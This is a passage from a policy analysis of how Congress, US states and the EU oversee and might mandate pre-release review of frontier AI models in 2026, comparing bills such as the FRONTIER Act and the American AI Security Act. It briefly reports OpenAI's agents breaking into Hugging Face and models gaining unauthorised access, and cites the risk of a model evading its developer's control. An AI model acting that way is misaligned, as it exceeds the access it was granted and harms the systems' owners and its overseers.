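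State officials used a stronger tool, the subpoena. Alabama's attorney general issued one to OpenAI in August. The text published by the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) covers any unauthorised access by the company's models in July, so OpenAI cannot answer only about the well-known Hugging Face attack. California's attorney general announced a subpoena on the day of Hawley's hearing, and OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Congress has no automatic right to what the states collect, but its committees could ask the states to share it.

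### The comparison with intelligence oversight

Congress already oversees secret work that most members can't see. Under 50 U.S.C. 3091, the president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that agencies expect to carry out. The committees should therefore often hear about these before they happen. The president must also promptly report any illegal intelligence activity and the planned correction.

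Section 3093 sets separate rules for covert action, in which the government tries to influence events abroad while hiding its role. The president must approve each operation in a written finding and normally report it to both intelligence committees before it starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit the notice to eight people, known as the Gang of Eight: the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chair and top minority member of each intelligence committee. If the president gives no advance notice, he or she must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

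Critics have long argued that eight members of Congress can be told about a programme without being able to check it. In July 2003, after a briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and couldn't consult staff or counsel, so he felt unable to evaluate the programme fully, let alone endorse it. He kept a sealed copy of the letter because he had few other ways to record his doubts. In 2006 the Congressional Research Service concluded that limiting those briefings to the eight appeared inconsistent with the law, because the surveillance did not seem to be covert action. The administration defended the practice by citing the risk of leaks.

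Congress tightened the rules in 2010. The president must now give written reasons for limiting notice to certain members and reconsider the limit within 180 days. The other committee members must receive at least a general description.

The comparison with AI companies is legally weak because the statute doesn't bind them. Agencies also depend on Congress for their budgets, while developers get most of their money from customers and investors. The duty might cover some of the government's own work with models, especially if the NSA used one in an intelligence operation, but it is less clear whether it covers routine testing of a commercial product.

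The comparison is more useful as a guide to procedure. A classified briefing on a new model can leave a member in Rockefeller's position, with alarming information and nobody to ask about it. Committees could borrow from the 2010 reforms by requiring a written reason whenever a company or agency wants to exclude members or staff, and by setting a date to reconsider the exclusion.

### How briefings go wrong

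Demonstrations can alarm members without teaching them much. After the April session on models without safeguards, Representative August Pfluger called what he had seen "very scary", A News reported. Staff should pick some of the tasks themselves on the day and ask to see failed attempts as well as successful ones.

Staff should also ask how many runs each percentage is based on. Some assurances can't be checked. Anthropic told Casar that its production safeguards would have prevented the behaviour in its three disclosed incidents, and Casar replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this while Anthropic withheld the logs. The claim may be true, but a committee should record it as the company's claim until someone has tested it.

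Secrecy can leave members unable to act on what they learn, because they can't quote a classified finding in a public letter or use it to explain a vote. Before the session ends, the committee and the agencies should agree on a few unclassified sentences that members may repeat. Agreed wording would also have helped with Mythos, when a senator and an unnamed official publicly described the same test in very different ways.

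The shortage of technical staff is harder to fix. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science. GAO has since built up a science and technology team, but it serves all of Congress. A committee could hire one or two people who have run model evaluations, or borrow them from a national laboratory. Without such help, staff may be unable to tell which of a company's answers should worry them, even if the company answers all eight questions honestly.

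## Proposals and laws that would make review mandatory

Several states and the European Union have put legal duties on developers of frontier models, and members of Congress have proposed more. No law in force requires a government to test a model before release. Of the main federal bills of 2026, only the American AI Security Act would clearly require this.

### Four legal designs

Lawmakers have four main ways to make some kind of review compulsory:

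- **Disclosure.** The developer must publish its safety framework or test results, or send them to an official.
- **Independent audit.** The developer must let a qualified outsider check its work.
- **Government testing before release.** Officials examine the model itself before customers get it.
- **Power to block.** An official or a judge can stop a release or switch a model off.

A law can combine them, and some depend on each other. For example, an official's power to block a release does little good if nobody has to tell the official about the danger.

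| Measure | Disclosure | Independent audit | Government testing before release | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | No | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | No | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, some of it only to the regulator | Code asks for outside evaluators, with exceptions | Regulator may test but doesn't have to | Yes |
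| Great American AI Act draft | Yes | Yes | Voluntary | No, but verifiers refer cases to prosecutors |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk |
| American AI Security Act | To the NSA | No | Yes | Yes, until a deadline passes |
| Senate draft | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, through a court |
| OpenAI's September proposal | Yes | Yes | Tests before release, by an unspecified tester | Unclear |

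### What the states require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. By the time a large developer launches a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

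SB 53 is stronger than a simple publication rule because a company must also follow its published framework. If the framework rules out releasing a model above some threshold, releasing it anyway would break the law. But the company writes the framework and can loosen the threshold as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's 2025 text would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Hochul's amendments largely replaced that approach with California's. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, which is less time than California allows.

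Illinois's SB 315 adds annual compliance audits from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. These audits check whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. Tam also describes a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

### What the EU's regulator gets before launch

The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, the Act's computing threshold. The Commission may therefore hear about a model months before it goes on sale. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, protect its weights and report serious incidents.

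Under the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, a company that signs must finish a safety framework at least two weeks before marketing the model and send it to the Commission's AI Office. By the day the model goes on the market, the company must also send the office a report on the model's risks and the reasons for going ahead. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version on time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance in some other way.

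The AI Office doesn't approve the report, and the company can launch without waiting for an answer. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to test a model itself, restrict or recall it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. European officials therefore have more power over a model than American officials do under the June order, although they would mostly use that power after the launch.

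### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4, 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Private verifiers could refer violations to federal and state attorneys general, and would have to if they found an imminent catastrophic risk, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

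Seven weeks later the same sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act. It kept much of the draft's plan for frontier models but would also let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between the draft and the Act, but the sponsors were probably already working on adding this power.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of outside check. Large developers would hire an auditor each year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. Very large developers would also need a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were good enough. The second check is more valuable because it could expose a framework that allows dangerous releases even when a company follows it perfectly.

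Under the bill, a developer passes if its safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill gives no method for weighing the two, so a model that promised new medicines and large economic gains could pass despite a considerable chance of causing mass death.

The verifier must report at least every six months but doesn't have to examine each model before launch, so a developer could release two or three models between reports. Commerce could order an extra assessment at any time, and the verifier would have seven days to issue a supplemental report if it decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The only fixed requirement at launch is that the developer must by then have published a report on the model's uses, restrictions and risk assessments. If it first gives the model to selected customers under confidentiality terms for security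 reasons, it can send the report to Commerce and publish it later.

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a present or impending risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Anyone who willfully violates an order could face up to 10 years in prison.

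Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials would have less freedom to act on the gravest risks than on milder ones. The clause looks like a response to the Fable shutdown in June, but it might not have prevented the shutdown, because officials could still have used export controls by citing a milder concern, such as a foreign government's access to the model.

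### A compulsory NSA review

Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act comes closest to a compulsory version of the June order. It would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it, along with information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans, MeriTalk reported. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

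The NSA would have 30 days to finish its review, with a single 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy it if the review wasn't finished in time.

The word "recommendations" is misleading, because the developer would usually have to follow them. In effect, an intelligence agency would set conditions on the sale of a commercial product, which the June order expressly doesn't authorise.

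July's AI Kill Switch Act would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The bill does not require review before release. It is mainly a response to accidents, and officials would still need some way to learn that a model had become dangerous.

### The Senate draft and the companies' proposals

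In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) attributes these terms to Reuters, which cited two Senate aides, a lobbyist and a person familiar with the talks.

The Senate draft would also create a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. Developers would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. This duty differs from all four designs because courts usually decide whether someone met it only after harm has occurred. The prospect of a lawsuit could still make a company more careful before a launch, but damages are a weak deterrent if the harm exceeds what the company could pay.

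The negotiators disagreed over who should run the tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test models.

Anthropic has shown lawmakers its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays Politico's reporting, the bill would require developers to test their models and disclose the findings. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would also assess the models periodically. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours after completing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend the model.

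Anthropic's draft uses the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. But it covers only risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model evading its developer's control, while the FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other main difference is who can stop a model. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to persuade a judge first, and no other part of the government could suspend a model. Anthropic probably wants this because of what happened to Fable. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which seems fair.

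OpenAI published a list of requirements on September 9. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that it included common testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment". An evaluation gate is a test that a developer must complete before deploying a model. In June, Altman had planned to ask Congress not to require government approval before release. The two positions are compatible if developers must run the test but can judge the results themselves, though that requirement would be much weaker than the word "gate" suggests.

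Some proposals, including Demis Hassabis's plan for an independent regulator, would assign safety review to a specialist body. A similar body in the securities industry is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation funded by brokers and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Authority writes rules, examines firms and can expel them from the industry. An AI version could pay technical staff more than the civil service does and update its tests quickly. It would also depend on fees from a handful of AI companies, so it would need strong government supervision.

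### A serious finding 20 days before launch

Suppose a very large developer plans to launch a model on June 21, 2027. On June 1, its testers discover that the model can take over a regional electricity network's control systems without human help. Suppose also that both federal bills in the table are law and the offices they depend on are running.

| | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act |
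|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Developer publishes its risk results and follows its own framework | Verifier refers an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary | NSA finishes its review and makes recommendations |
| By when | June 21 | Within 72 hours of the verifier's decision | June 21, or July 21 with an extension |
| If nobody acts | Model launches; the state can sue later | Model launches | Model can launch once the deadline passes |

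In California, a company doesn't have to tell any state official before launch day that a test found a dangerous ability in its model. Such a finding isn't a critical safety incident under SB 53, because nothing has gone wrong yet. The launch is legal if the company's framework allows it and the company's report is honest.

The FRONTIER Act lets the verifier demand records at any time but sets no deadline for the developer to volunteer a test result, so the verifier may not learn of a risk promptly. If the verifier learns of a result on June 4 and decides on June 7 that the risk is imminent, it must tell the Secretary by June 10. The Secretary may then issue a provisional order, without first giving the developer the usual notice and chance to fix the problem, but isn't required to.

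If the Secretary serves a provisional order on June 15, it takes effect that day and lapses by July 30. The developer has until June 25 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. If both use all their time, the Secretary has only from July 25 to July 30 to issue a final order. That order would last 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding. No court could review the provisional order before the final one, except on constitutional claims. A company could therefore lose a product for 45 days, more than twice as long as Fable was offline, without a judge looking at the evidence. Anthropic's draft avoids this by requiring Commerce to go to court first, but the model could launch while the judge was deciding.

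Under the American AI Security Act, a developer that wanted to launch on June 21 would have to give the NSA access by May 22, assuming the 30-day review starts that day. The finding would therefore come on the tenth day of the review. The NSA would have 20 days left to confirm it and recommend a fix, or 50 with an extension. Of the three laws, only this one would give officials access to the model before the developer found the problem.

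All three laws let a model launch if officials do nothing. Under drug law, by contrast, a company can't sell a new drug until the regulator approves it. The NSA bill's default protects developers if the agency stops responding, and it gives the NSA a reason to finish on time. But if there are too few reviewers, models could launch after a wait without a completed review. In November 2026 alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released at least six models. Many of them might not have been covered, but at that pace reviews could pile up quickly.

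The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would have barred developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in federal testing. A compromise would allow release once the review deadline passed, but hold the model for a fixed extra period if reviewers had already recorded a serious finding.

### Delay and the race with China

The NSA bill could delay a model by up to 60 days, longer than the seven weeks that a leading model typically keeps its lead. Each substantial modification would require another review. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in 153 days, with one version in between. If both updates had counted as substantial and each review had taken the full 60 days, the company would have had a model under review for 120 of those days.

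Gottheimer replied that his bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation". A better answer is that a review delays a release less if it overlaps with the developer's final tests. The FRONTIER Act avoids routine delay by limiting intervention to imminent risks, but this leaves most launches without a mandatory outside test.

Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor of both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act, said that America should lead in AI and not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. She was arguing against separate state laws, but opponents of federal review can also argue that mandatory review would slow American companies, while a Chinese developer could publish its weights from abroad and ignore the requirement.

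UK AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking. By that estimate, a 60-day wait would use up about 30% to 50% of the lead in public releases. It would reduce the lead in research much less, because an American company can keep developing its next model while the NSA examines the current one. The trusted partners could also use the time to fix flaws before a comparable Chinese model appeared. The argument about China is therefore a good reason to keep deadlines short, but a weaker reason to have no review.

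Gottheimer's companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese AI off federal devices. This would protect government computers from those models but wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading one to attack a hospital.

### Rules that suit the largest companies

OpenAI and Anthropic are both asking for regulation, which makes some people suspicious. Stanciuc observed that a company asking for rules usually wants them in a particular form. A firm with billions in revenue can pay for auditors and lawyers and withstand a month's wait far more easily than a start-up can.

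In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin, another sponsor, replied that the FRONTIER Act covers only a "handful of companies". That is mostly true of the expensive duties, which apply only to developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI, but anyone who trains a model above the computing threshold must publish a report at launch.

Large companies could benefit more from the details than from the costs. A rule that only a judge can stop a model is valuable to a company whose products Commerce switched off in June. Paid verifiers could also suit developers if they can shop around for a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act bars annual auditors and developers from holding financial interests in each other, and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. It lets Commerce set the conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers.

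The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports licensed verifiers because they would draw on the industry's specialists and have commercial reasons to do the job well. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, welcomed a competitive market for verifiers. Competition could improve quality if developers wanted the most respected verifier, but it could lower standards if they mainly wanted an easy pass. The bill protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which removes one reason to be careful. The main protection against lenient verifiers would be Commerce's power to revoke their licences.

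### Replacing the state laws

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would stop states from regulating the subjects the act covers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office identifies California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of the clause. States could still protect minors, regulate how people use AI and set rules for their own purchases. The June draft would have gone further by blocking state laws that specifically regulate the development of a model, but only for three years, whereas the FRONTIER Act's preemption has no time limit.

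Supporters want a single set of rules, arguing that a national baseline would support innovation and reduce fragmentation, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the June draft would turn the minimum that states have set into a federal maximum. OpenAI has suggested a compromise it calls "reverse federalism", in which states build a common baseline and Congress later adopts it. In September, OpenAI backed four California bills, two of which Governor Gavin Newsom had signed the day before.

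Preemption is easiest to defend if the federal law is stronger than the laws it replaces. The FRONTIER Act is stronger than SB 53 on audits and emergency powers but weaker on whistleblowers. The June draft would have protected employees and contractors who reported AI violations, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the July bill, notes that the sponsors left those protections out. Employees could still report an incident to Commerce, but the bill wouldn't protect their jobs.

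The FRONTIER Act could also end California's requirement up to a year before its federal replacement starts, because the bill would give developers a year to publish their federal frameworks but sets no later date for preemption to begin. A state could argue that its existing law survives because the bill bars states from imposing "new" obligations, but the sponsors' summary contradicts this. Congress could prevent the gap by letting each state duty continue until the matching federal one begins.

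### Whether the government can do the work

Compulsory testing needs skilled testers, and the Commerce Department's testing centre has too few. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre through fiscal 2029, ten times its current budget. The FRONTIER Act dropped this funding and gave most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on LessWrong, criticises the bill for creating the position in a single line of its definitions. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary would have to write rules for safety frameworks, for licensing verifiers and for deciding when a modified model needs a new report. The bill provides no money for this beyond fees that cover the cost of registration.

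The official could also raise the bill's computing and spending thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the bill to dangerous models trained with less computing.

Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. That is a good reason to use the NSA for classified threats, but the agency may not have enough people to review every covered model in a month. Congress could phase in the requirement, covering only the few most capable models until the agency shows it can meet its deadlines.

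Commerce has already shown that it can take a model off the market without a statute, which weakens some critics' argument that an agency without the staff for a good review shouldn't have the power to require one. A law with published criteria, deadlines and an appeal would limit Commerce's power as well as add to it. This probably helps explain why two of the companies the law would regulate are asking for one.

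### Where the bills stand after the midterms

By early December 2026, none of these federal proposals had become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to its energy and science committees on July 23. No committee is publicly known to have voted on it since, and Trahan has been reworking it. The Great American AI Act remains a discussion draft. The American AI Security Act is with the House energy and intelligence committees.

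In the Senate, Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. He said in September that the committee might hold one, but the negotiators had published no text by mid-month, and regulation stalled. Anthropic's draft is not known to have a sponsor. Grande (2026) reported for Law360 that on November 30 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI again called for tighter rules, pointing to their own decisions to hold back models.

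The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then expires. S. 5616, a Senate bill that would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, expired this way at the end of the previous Congress. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in January, but the bills will need new committee referrals and votes.

The midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from that date, so they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get hearings. Cruz will lose his chairmanship and Thune will no longer be majority leader, so two of the three Senate negotiators will have less control over the schedule. Trahan and Gottheimer will move into the House majority, which Obernolte and Lawler's party will lose. Gottheimer said in November that the next Congress could legislate on national security, critical infrastructure and accountability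 for rogue AI agents.

The change probably improves the chances of mandatory testing and makes broad preemption harder to pass, since several groups that opposed preemption were pressing Trahan in particular. But most Senate bills need 60 votes, so Democrats will still need Republican support. They will also need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto, and he has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces". The most likely compromise may be a bill that combines testing with some protection from state laws. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress meets, so the largest developers will have new state duties before that Congress can hold its first hearing on a federal replacement.
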